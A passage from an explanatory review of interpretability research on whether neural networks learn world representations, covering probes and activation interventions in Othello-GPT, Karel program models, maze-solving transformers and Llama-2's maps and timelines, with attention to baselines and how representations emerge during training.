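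In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurate such shortcuts can be by training classifiers on summaries of the move list, without using the network. Classifiers given only the tile's location and the move number were 62% accurate. Accuracy rose to 80% when the summaries also included whether the tile had been played, by whom and how long ago, but not any later changes of colour. The linear probe's best score on the trained network, 79.6%, is therefore no better than that of a classifier that ignores these changes, but the nonlinear probe's 98.3% is far higher.

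Garg's classifiers measure how much of the board can be inferred from the moves without the one calculation that makes Othello difficult, which is more specific than what an untrained baseline can measure.

### Changing one disc inside the network

A nonlinear probe might still compute some of the flips itself. To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed activations in the middle of a run. For example, if the probe decodes a white disc on E6, a researcher might change the activations so that it decodes a black one.

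The researcher runs the network on the moves so far and stops after the fourth layer. The probe reads the activation x at the last move, and a loss L measures how far its report is from the desired board, which is the same except for a black disc on E6. Training a probe would adjust the probe's weights to reduce this loss. Here, the weights stay fixed and the activation changes instead:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

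where α sets the size of the step. After a number of steps, the probe reports black on E6, and the researcher passes the edited activation to the next layer. That layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which nobody has edited, and it partly restores the white disc. The researcher therefore repeats the edit after every remaining layer, and then looks at the predicted moves.

The researchers compare the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. Each illegal move on the network's list counts as an error, as does each legal move missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Because both lists have N entries, each illegal move on the network's list leaves out a legal one. Errors therefore come in pairs, and the list was exactly right in at least 94% of cases. In another 1,000 cases, the edit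 produced a board that no legal game can reach and that could not have appeared in training. The average there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The test compares the edited activations only with unedited ones. A strict test of causal use would also include random changes of the same size. This test is still demanding, because a random change could easily spoil the old predictions but would be very unlikely to produce the complete list of legal moves for a particular new board.

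### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Both players move by enclosing the other player's discs, so the network can predict moves for either player without tracking which discs are black. When they relabelled every tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe on the same trained network reached 99.6% accuracy.

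To see why the old labels failed, let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = s · p

Suppose the network stores s along some direction in its activations, so that a positive value means "black" on black's turns and "white" on white's turns. A linear probe for colour has to apply the same rule on every turn, so any accuracy it gains on one player's turns it loses on the other's. Adding p to the activation doesn't help, because the colour depends on the product of s and p, which no weighted sum of the two can equal. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and this is probably what the nonlinear probes did.

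In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and ran linear probes on it with both sets of labels. Black and white labels gave 75 to 76% accuracy at every layer. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the last. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess models, where linear probes can recover the owner of a piece relative to the player to move, but not its absolute colour.

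The choice of label could badly distort the estimated date of acquisition. Under a halfway rule, the board counts as decodable once the linear probe reaches about 86%. With black and white labels, the probe never does, even in the finished network, so a researcher would conclude that the network never acquires the board. Switching to a nonlinear probe avoids that mistake but may still put the onset too late, since the probe then needs both s and p in a form it can combine. A similar delay appears across layers. The linear probe with relative labels passes 98% after layer 4 in Hazineh and colleagues' network, while the nonlinear probe with colour labels doesn't pass it until layer 6 in the original one. The networks and probe designs also differ, so the labels may not account for the whole delay.

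The relative labels need their own baseline. Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, but always guessing "empty" would get about 47%, so something is wrong with that figure. Garg offers a more useful comparison, in which knowing who placed each disc but ignoring flips gives 81%, and a linear probe on the trained network gets 99%.

The right labels also make the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activation at each layer, such as the probe's "mine" direction for a given tile, with no gradient steps. This cut the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of the original method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which cut the error from 2.73 to 0.02. Gradient descent can find unusual activations that satisfy the probe, so a similar result from adding a fixed vector is better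 evidence that the network itself uses these directions.

### A readable board that comes too late

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers, where the probe was most accurate, had no effect on the predicted moves.

The same happened in a much smaller network with only one layer. It chose legal moves at least about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the large network, but editing the network's internal board state didn't change its moves in the expected way. Four layers with one attention head each were enough for the edits to work.

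Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks don't use the board causally, but there is a narrower explanation for their result. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of tiles, such as an empty tile, then an opponent's, then the player's own. After the last layer, only the readout remains, and it scores each move by a weighted sum, which can't check for such combinations reliably. A board representation that appears at that point comes too late for the network to use, whatever part it may have played inside the layer. An intervention can therefore fail because of where the researcher applies it, so a study of checkpoints would have to test several layers at each checkpoint before concluding that the network doesn't yet use the board.

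### Criteria for a world model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues called the board a "world model", a term that researchers use in many senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can check. Let W be the world, here a game in progress, and let α be the process that turns it into input, here writing down the moves. Let f₁ be the network's computation up to some layer, f₂ the rest of it, and M a simplified picture of the world, here the board. The layer contains a model of the world if there is a simple function g such that

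g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

where φ is the map from the game to the board. In other words, g is a successful probe. As with usable information, researchers have to fix in advance which functions count as simple. In practice, the equation only has to hold approximately.

On its own, this condition is too easy to meet, so they add others:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets M directly from the input. Otherwise the data already contained it.
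- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function gets M from the output. If the task is to report the board, it's no surprise to find one inside. The word has nothing to do with sudden appearance during training.
- It is *causal* if some varying aspect of the output depends on the layer only through M, so that changing M changes that aspect predictably. It is causally complete if M determines the whole output.

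Othello-GPT's representation of which tiles are empty isn't learned in this sense, because a linear function of the move list already gives that information. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by finding that the network's "empty" direction is nearly opposite to a signal that the first layer's attention copies from the moves, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Disc ownership does count as learned, because it depends on flips that Garg's classifiers couldn't recover from simple summaries of the moves. The board also seems to be emergent, since a list of legal moves doesn't determine who owns many of the discs. This should still be checked with a probe on the network's output scores, which might contain more information about the board than the list does. The interventions support a causal role for the board, but it is much less clear whether the board is causally complete.

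These criteria apply to a network at one moment, but a researcher could apply them to every checkpoint. Different networks may meet them in different orders. The criteria would at least prevent the researcher from concluding that a network has acquired a representation of the board as soon as a probe can tell which tiles are empty.

### One board or many local rules?

If the board representation were causally complete, the later layers would have to get all the information they need from it. They could use one general procedure or many small rules that each check a few tiles.

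Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found many such rules. For each neuron in the parts of the network between the attention steps, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the state of the board, the last move and the discs it had flipped. Each tree had at most four tests in a row, such as whether E2 held an opponent's disc. In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced those neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

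They also tested individual rules. For instance, a tile can become a legal move along a diagonal or along a row. If separate neurons detect the two patterns, removing the diagonal neurons should lower the move's probability only when the diagonal makes it legal. For the 48 tiles outside the central 4×4 area, removing the targeted neurons lowered the move's probability by 0.062 on average when their own pattern was present and by 0.031 when a control pattern was. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls. The network does use these rules, but removing the neurons usually did not lower the probability that far, so other parts of the network must also detect that the move is legal.

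These rules mostly seem to depend on the network's representation of the board, not replace it. Singh and colleagues also built trees from the board state that linear probes read in the activations, and these performed about as well as trees built from the true board. Local rules may also help construct the representation. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier finding of a neuron that fires when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and that then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". But they also cite circuits that pass changes of ownership along from move to move and don't follow local rules. The network may therefore be best described as many narrow rules that read and update a shared record of the board, with no single procedure for playing Othello.

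The network seems to find some moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which a probe got all 64 tiles right, and the first at which the readout would already give the correct list of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Requiring all 64 tiles is strict, since a move depends on only a few of them, but looser criteria showed similar trends. Late in the game, few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder rule would often suffice. Even so, adding board directions in 1,000 late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average error of 0.11. The network therefore appears to have more than one way of finding late moves, including one that uses the board.

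Rule violations point to the same phase of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with an error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the top choice, but it shows that the network has learned the rules less completely than that rate suggests. The network might be relying partly on shortcuts, since one that computed every move from a perfect representation of the board would have no obvious reason to get worse as the board fills up.

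Cao and colleagues also fed illegal moves into the network and measured how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. It moved farther for an illegal move than for a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This figure was 76% for moves to an empty tile that enclose nothing, but only 60% for moves to an occupied tile. The researchers left causal tests for later work, so these results don't show that the network checks moves against the rules.

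The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on championship games. That network can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. In the championship network of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of tiles at the best layer, compared with more than 25% in an untrained network. Probes can therefore find much of the board in a network of this kind even though its moves don't depend consistently on the board.

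### A before and an after, but no date

All the probe results above come from untrained or finished networks. They show that training produced a usable board representation, but not when it did so, or whether the network had already learned shortcuts that find legal moves in many positions. Hazineh and colleagues tracked how often their networks chose legal moves during training, but trained their probes only at the end. No study seems to have probed Othello-GPT at intermediate checkpoints.

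The closest study, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), follows a chess network's predicted moves through training. In one example, the probabilities start almost uniform and then concentrate on the player's own pieces. Across many positions, the network first learns to produce a single legal move, in familiar kinds of position before unfamiliar ones, and only later gives high probability to all the legal moves. These results date only the network's competence, but they show that competence in a board game develops in stages. An Othello network that always picks a legal move may still be far from identifying them all, so a representation of the board could appear between these two abilities.

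The missing Othello study would need both sets of labels at every checkpoint, because a half-trained network may not yet store discs as "mine" and "theirs". It could use Garg's 81% for disc placement without flips as a fixed reference, since that figure depends only on the moves. It would also need to add the board directions to the network's activations at each checkpoint, to find out when the predicted moves begin to change to fit the edited board.

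## Programs for a grid robot: a probe that succeeds too early

The Othello researchers probed only untrained and fully trained networks. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) probed a language model about every 5% of training, so they could compare how a representation and the skill it might serve developed. Their first curve was misleading early in training because they tested the probes on programs the model had written.

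### Writing programs for Karel

Karel is a robot in a teaching language that Stanford developed in the 1970s. It stands on an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers and faces one of four directions. Jin and Rinard used five commands and left out loops and conditions, so each program is a plain list. The command "move" takes the robot one space forward unless an obstacle blocks it, "turnLeft" and "turnRight" turn it on the spot, and "putMarker" and "pickMarker" add or remove a marker on its space.

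They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands, ran each on five random grids, and recorded the grid before and after each run. Each training text contained these five pairs of grids followed by the program, but no grids from partway through a run. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next symbol in these texts.

In each test, the model receives five pairs of grids from an unseen program and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Any program that does this counts as correct, and the generative accuracy is the share of correct programs over 10,000 tests.

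Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activation, averaged over all layers, as it chose each command. They then ran the program up to and including that command and noted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. At every checkpoint they trained a new linear probe and new probes with one and two hidden layers to predict these three features from this averaged activation. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three features.

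### Three phases of training

| Phase | Part of training | Programs the model writes | Generative accuracy | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First 50% | Repetitive | About 10% | Noisy, but apparently high |
| Syntax acquisition | 50–75% | Increasingly varied | 10% to 25% | Fall to a minimum |
| Semantics acquisition | Last 25% | Varied | 25% to 92.4% | Rise steadily |

The 10% accuracy in the first phase is less impressive than it looks. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every test with the same program, nine pickMarkers in a row. The robot hides the markers on its own space, so this program changes nothing visible. It is correct whenever the original program also leaves the visible grid unchanged, which short programs often do. For instance, two in five one-command programs consist of a marker command. If all lengths from one to ten are equally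 common in the tests, a program that does nothing solves about 12% of them. The competence curve therefore needs a baseline too, and here that baseline is about as high as the model's accuracy for the first half of training.

### A probe with little to learn

The nine pickMarkers also explain the high probe scores. The robot never moves, so a probe can always give the same position and be right every time. The direction and the obstacle stay as they were in the starting grid. If a probe got 100% on position, 50% on direction and 75% on obstacles (invented figures), it would score 72%, higher than the linear probe's 63.2% on the finished model.

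Once the model writes more varied programs, the probes have to predict where each program takes the robot, and all three fall to their lowest scores. A researcher who dated the representation by the first checkpoint above some fixed score could easily place it in the babbling phase, long before the model could write correct programs. The representation would appear to come first because the test data changed.

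In the second half of training, the probe scores rise together with generative accuracy. A straight-line fit between the two has an R² of 0.90 for the linear probe, 0.89 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.82 for the probe with two, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But these values come from only about ten checkpoints, and any two curves that climb over the same period will correlate strongly. The correlation doesn't show which curve rose first, or whether either depends on the other.

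One way to avoid the artefact is to feed the model the same programs at every checkpoint. Jin and Rinard tried this with the original programs, but on the finished model the probes scored lower than on the model's own programs. They had recorded each activation before the model received the command, and a model can predict its own next command much better than a random one. Using the probe to predict the robot's state one command earlier avoids this problem.

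Researchers should still train a new probe at each checkpoint. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that, as a model was trained further with rewards for code, a probe from the starting checkpoint lost more accuracy than probes trained afresh at each step. A researcher who kept the old probe could mistake its growing mismatch with the activations for a loss of information.

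The same study shows that counting only a model's first choice also exaggerates the gap between a probe and the model's output. Six models had to track the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline rate. However, the probe never beat the model's own output scores, and the value it recovered was often the model's second choice.

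### Same program, new meanings

Even when the programs vary, a good probe score has two possible explanations. The model may work out the robot's state as it writes, or its activations may contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe may learn to execute those commands because it trains on the correct states. Training the probe on random labels can't distinguish these explanations, because random labels destroy the rules by which each command changes the state, so the probe can't learn to execute the commands.

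Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the activations but changed what the commands mean. In the "flipped" version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command changes: move and putMarker turn the robot left, turnLeft and pickMarker turn it right, and turnRight moves it forward. They ran the same programs under the new rules to get new states, then trained new probes to predict those states from the old activations.

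In this example, the robot starts at (0, 0), facing north on an open part of the grid, and runs the program "move, turnRight, move, putMarker". The first coordinate is the number of spaces east and the second is the number of spaces north.

| Command | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north |
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
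| turnRight | (0, 1), east | (−1 × 0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
| move | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
| putMarker | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), east |

On this path, flipping swaps east with west and multiplies the first coordinate by −1, which makes no difference while that coordinate is 0. The adversarial path has no such simple relation to the original.

After the third command, the original probe has to predict (1, 1) and east, while the adversarial probe has to predict (−1, 0) and south from the same activation. If the activations contain only a list of commands, the adversarial probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the original probe learned the original ones. If they contain the robot's actual state, the adversarial probe has to convert that state into another, so it should do worse.

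The new probes did worse. The table shows their scores on the finished model (in %) and the drops, which Jin and Rinard calculated before rounding.

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

The flipped drop shrinks as the probe grows, perhaps because a larger probe can do the conversion itself. Number the directions clockwise from north, as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the robot starts in direction d₀ and has made r more right turns than left turns, it now faces

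d = d₀ + r (mod 4)

and under the flipped rules it faces

d′ = d₀ − r = 2d₀ − d (mod 4)

This swaps east and west if the robot started facing north or south, and swaps north and south if it started facing east or west. A linear probe can't switch between these two rules depending on the starting direction, but a probe with hidden layers can.

Subtracting the flipped score from the original one removes the early peak. The difference stays close to zero during babbling and becomes clearly positive only around the last phase, when generative accuracy rises sharply. After this correction, there is no sign that the representation came long before the skill. Checkpoints were 5% of training apart, so a short lead in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

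But a difference of zero during babbling doesn't show that the model represented nothing. A program of nine pickMarkers leaves the robot in the same state under both sets of rules, so the two probes have identical labels, and the difference would be zero whatever the activations contained. The adversarial difference doesn't have this problem, but it was noisy in that phase and often negative. Some repetitive programs are easier to follow under the new rules than under the old ones.

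Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model was recalling grids from training. All training programs had at least six commands, so training never showed the model the result of a program's first five. Yet the probe with one hidden layer predicted direction with 76 to 80% accuracy after one to five commands, compared with 82% after six. Its accuracy on position fell from 93% after one command to 62% after eight, as expected if errors build up with each command. The slight peak for direction at six suggests that the model relies partly on recall.

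### How much of the drop comes from the model?

In a second paper, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) pointed out two flaws in this control. First, the prompt contains the final grids produced by the original rules, so activations that merely pass on the prompt help a probe for the original states more than a probe for the new ones. Second, the adversarial version treats marker commands, which don't change the robot's position or direction, as turns. This may make the states harder to predict for any probe and any model.

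An experiment in the first paper suggests that the first flaw matters. Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the original programs. For the robot's state one command earlier, the linear probe's flipped drop was 0.7 points, compared with 4.5 in the main experiment. For the probe with two hidden layers, it was 0.1 instead of 1.7. The adversarial drops were still substantial, at 5 to 15 points, but the second flaw affects those.

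The second paper sets out what a sound control needs. Let a(X, Y) be a probe's accuracy when the model trained on programs with meanings X and the probe's labels follow meanings Y. The model's contribution under the original meanings M is

a(M, M) − a(M′, M)

which compares the real model with one trained in a world where the commands have the new meanings M′. Measuring this directly would require training a second model. But if the new meanings satisfy a(M, M′) ≥ a(M′, M), then

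a(M, M) − a(M′, M) ≥ a(M, M) − a(M, M′)

The right-hand side can be computed with only a second probe. The drop is then a lower bound on the model's contribution. The paper also requires that a(M′, M′) ≥ a(M, M), meaning that the new rules are no harder for a model trained on them than the old rules are for a model trained on the old ones.

To meet these conditions, Jin and Rinard trained another model of the same size and probed it on random programs, with a copy of the starting grid in place of the final one. They rotated the meanings of move, turnLeft and turnRight and left the marker commands unchanged. Since all commands are equally common in random programs, neither set of rules should be harder. For states after six to ten commands, the drop was about 12 points for a probe with one hidden layer and 15 for a probe with two. For shorter and longer programs, it was about 4 and 7 points.

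This is better evidence than the original control that the model contributes something. But when they swapped only the two turns, the drop was noise around zero. They attribute this to the mirrored paths being similar, which is plausible for probes with hidden layers but less so for a linear one. By their argument, one positive result with a valid set of new meanings is enough, and a result of zero is weak evidence. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on which new meanings the researcher picks, so it can't measure how much the model represents.

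### Changing labels does not test use

An "intervention" in these papers changes the meanings of the commands, and so the probe's labels. It doesn't change the activations or the programs the model writes. The experiments can't show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose its next command. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard called this an open question and said that the experiments "are not designed to answer" it.

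A researcher could answer this by changing the activation at each checkpoint to encode a robot one space further east, then checking whether the model's remaining commands lead to the goal from there. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) uses a related behavioural test. It also keeps programs fixed and changes their rules, but puts the new rules in the prompt to see whether a model's reasoning follows them. This tests what the model can do, again without changing its activations.

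### Mazes: timing in one study, interventions in another

Researchers have found a similar pattern in transformers that solve mazes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained models to write the shortest path through a maze from a shuffled list of the open connections between neighbouring cells, followed by a start and a target. One model, "jirpy", trained on mazes with forks, and another, "hallway", trained on mazes without forks, where it mostly had to follow a corridor.

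Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes to predict every wall of the maze from a single activation, at the symbol just before the path. The model has written nothing at that point, so its changing outputs can't affect the probe's data as they did with Karel. In jirpy, the probes improved most when the model's performance improved most, but no clear linear representation of the maze formed in hallway. The researchers called this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the representation plays a causal role.

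The prompt lists the maze's connections, so the model only has to gather them in one place. Even counting how often each cell appears in the list would reveal how many open sides it has, and the outer walls are always present. The probes therefore need an untrained baseline. Some other models in the study solved mazes well although linear probes couldn't recover the maze from them, so either the task doesn't require this representation or those models store it in another form.

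Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, intervened on two new models that solved about 95% of mazes. Earlier attempts to intervene along the directions of linear probes had failed. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer and looked for latents that indicate a particular connection in the maze. For 200 examples per connection, they switched a latent on to add the connection or set it to zero to remove it, then checked whether the model's path fitted the altered maze. Inserting the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction did not change the models' behaviour.

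Adding connections worked better than removing them. In one model, "Stan", 35% of additions succeeded and every removal failed. The failed removals are weak evidence about the latents, because testing a removal requires a prompt that lists an extra connection, and Stan couldn't solve mazes with lists longer than those in its training. The successful additions are more informative, because Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that Spies and colleagues added to its activations, even though it failed when the same connection made the prompt longer. Spies and colleagues did not repeat the additions at earlier checkpoints, so their results don't show whether Stan could use such a connection before it learned to solve mazes.

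## Places and dates: how much word statistics already contain

The Othello and Karel researchers generated their own training data, so they could work out how much information it already contained. This is harder with ordinary text. People use many of the same words, such as "French" and "Rhône", when they write about Lyon and Marseille, so a network could learn that the two cities are alike without learning where either is. A probe for location might then succeed by using these associations.

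### A map inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps and timelines in Meta's Llama-2 language models. They collected the names and coordinates of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States, and 20,000 in New York City. For time, they used the death years of 37,500 historical figures, the dates of 31,000 songs, films and books, and the dates of 28,000 newspaper headlines.

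They ran each name through a model and recorded the activation at the end of the name after every layer. Their probe was ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. If each row of A is an activation and each row of Y holds the matching coordinates, the weights are

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They scored the probe on unseen names by R², which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

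Linear probes predicted the locations of places around the world with an R² of 0.88 in the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 in the one with 70 billion. R² was 0.79 and 0.84 for year of death, but only 0.22 and 0.36 for locations within New York. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still mostly worked on that type. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though they did not count a map alone as a causal model of the world.

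They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the activations contain only a separate feature for each country. A linear probe can then predict latitude as

ŷ = Σ_c ȳ_c · 1[the place is in country c]

where ȳ_c is the average latitude of country c. This puts every place at the centre of its country and looks like a map, but all the geometry comes from the probe's training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. The error for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so chance is 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence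 that the model had learned the geometry itself, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

### How word counts make a map

Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such vectors contain geography. The starting point is a table that compares how often words i and j occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

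PMI(i, j) = log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

Here P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. If "Lyon" occurs near "French" 50 times as often as it would by chance, the entry is log 50, or about 3.9. "Marseille" has high entries in many of the same columns as "Lyon", while the high entries for "Osaka" are in other columns. Word2vec in effect compresses each row to a few hundred numbers by keeping the strongest patterns in the table, so "Lyon" and "Marseille" get similar vectors even if no sentence mentions both.

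Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two places depends only on the distance between them. In that case, the strongest patterns are slow waves across the map, such as one that is positive in the east and negative in the west. A linear probe can add up waves to recover a coordinate, much as a Fourier series does for x between −1 and 1:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

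The first few waves give a rough position, and more waves make it more precise. On a two-dimensional map, halving the squared error takes about four times as many waves. The proof requires evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around at the edges, but Karkada and colleagues found similar slowly varying patterns for US states in word vectors and in a language model.

The geographic structure doesn't depend on sentences that name two places together. In a similar test with months, Karkada and colleagues deleted every pairing of two months from Wikipedia's word co-occurrence statistics. The months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "hurricane" occur more often near some months than others.

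### The same names without a network

Liétard and colleagues had already found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities little better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the weak results to the small size of those models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) therefore tested static word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of world places and historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same train-test split.

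The simplest version represents a name by the average of its words' vectors. Predictions from these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Two towns with the same name get the same average, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers only names that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
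|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Many words correlate with a place's longitude, and some of these associations are easy to recognise. The GloVe vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue.

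The article vectors have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which one is meant from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was a source for the list of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that word associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

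How closely the article vectors match Pythia also depends on the measure. The two have almost the same R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight, so Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly, perhaps because it confuses those names with other places.

An untrained network can't replace a baseline built from word co-occurrence statistics, because its word vectors are random and contain none of those statistics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts planetary motion. A linear probe for position had an R² of about 0 before training, when the vectors for the input symbols were random, and 0.86 afterwards. The same rise in a language model could come entirely from learning which words occur together.

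### What the extra accuracy consists of

Llama-2 clearly beats the static vectors on places, but knowing each place's country would be enough to do so. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the networks. For dates of death, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A high R² therefore doesn't rule out Gurnee and Tegmark's own objection that the activations might contain country membership but no map.

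Barenholtz also measured how well each probe orders places within a country, by subtracting the country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating the differences. On the full set of places, the correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For dates within a century, no representation had a correlation above 0.14. He concludes that the networks' advantage lies mostly in sorting names into the right country or century, which richer word associations could also do.

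Poor ordering within groups is weaker evidence against a map than it seems, because it may only mean that the map is coarse. A timeline with a typical error of 84 years would also get most of the order within a century wrong, and a map with a typical error of 758 km would blur locations within most countries.

In a further test in the same paper, Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53, since the probe no longer had to separate countries. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the ordering that the probe found within countries is therefore absent from those word vectors, at least in linear form, although vectors for whole articles might account for more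 of it.

Holding out a whole continent is a harder test than holding out one country, because neighbouring countries no longer provide clues. Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. All the representations did worse than guessing the average of the test places. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he split the names at random. With the Americas held out, its median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees. This is evidence against a single direction for longitude that works across the globe, because a probe trained on the other continents should have found at least part of it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because several directions may track longitude equally well in the training continents, and the training data don't determine which of them also works in the Americas.

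The results were better for dates. When Barenholtz held out each of five periods in turn, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for all the static vectors. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, a period with training examples on both sides, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe. This is modest evidence that the networks contain an ordering of periods that static vectors lack.

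One can also apply the held-out test to text a model generates. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions from training, while models that received a continuous encoding of position did better in districts left out of training. Good recall of places seen in training is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe places it has not seen.

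### Moving a city inside the network

Static vectors can't show whether a network uses the location that a probe decodes. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, does. Using the method that Li, Hopkins and colleagues applied to Othello discs, they edited activations by following a probe's gradient until the probe decoded a different location.

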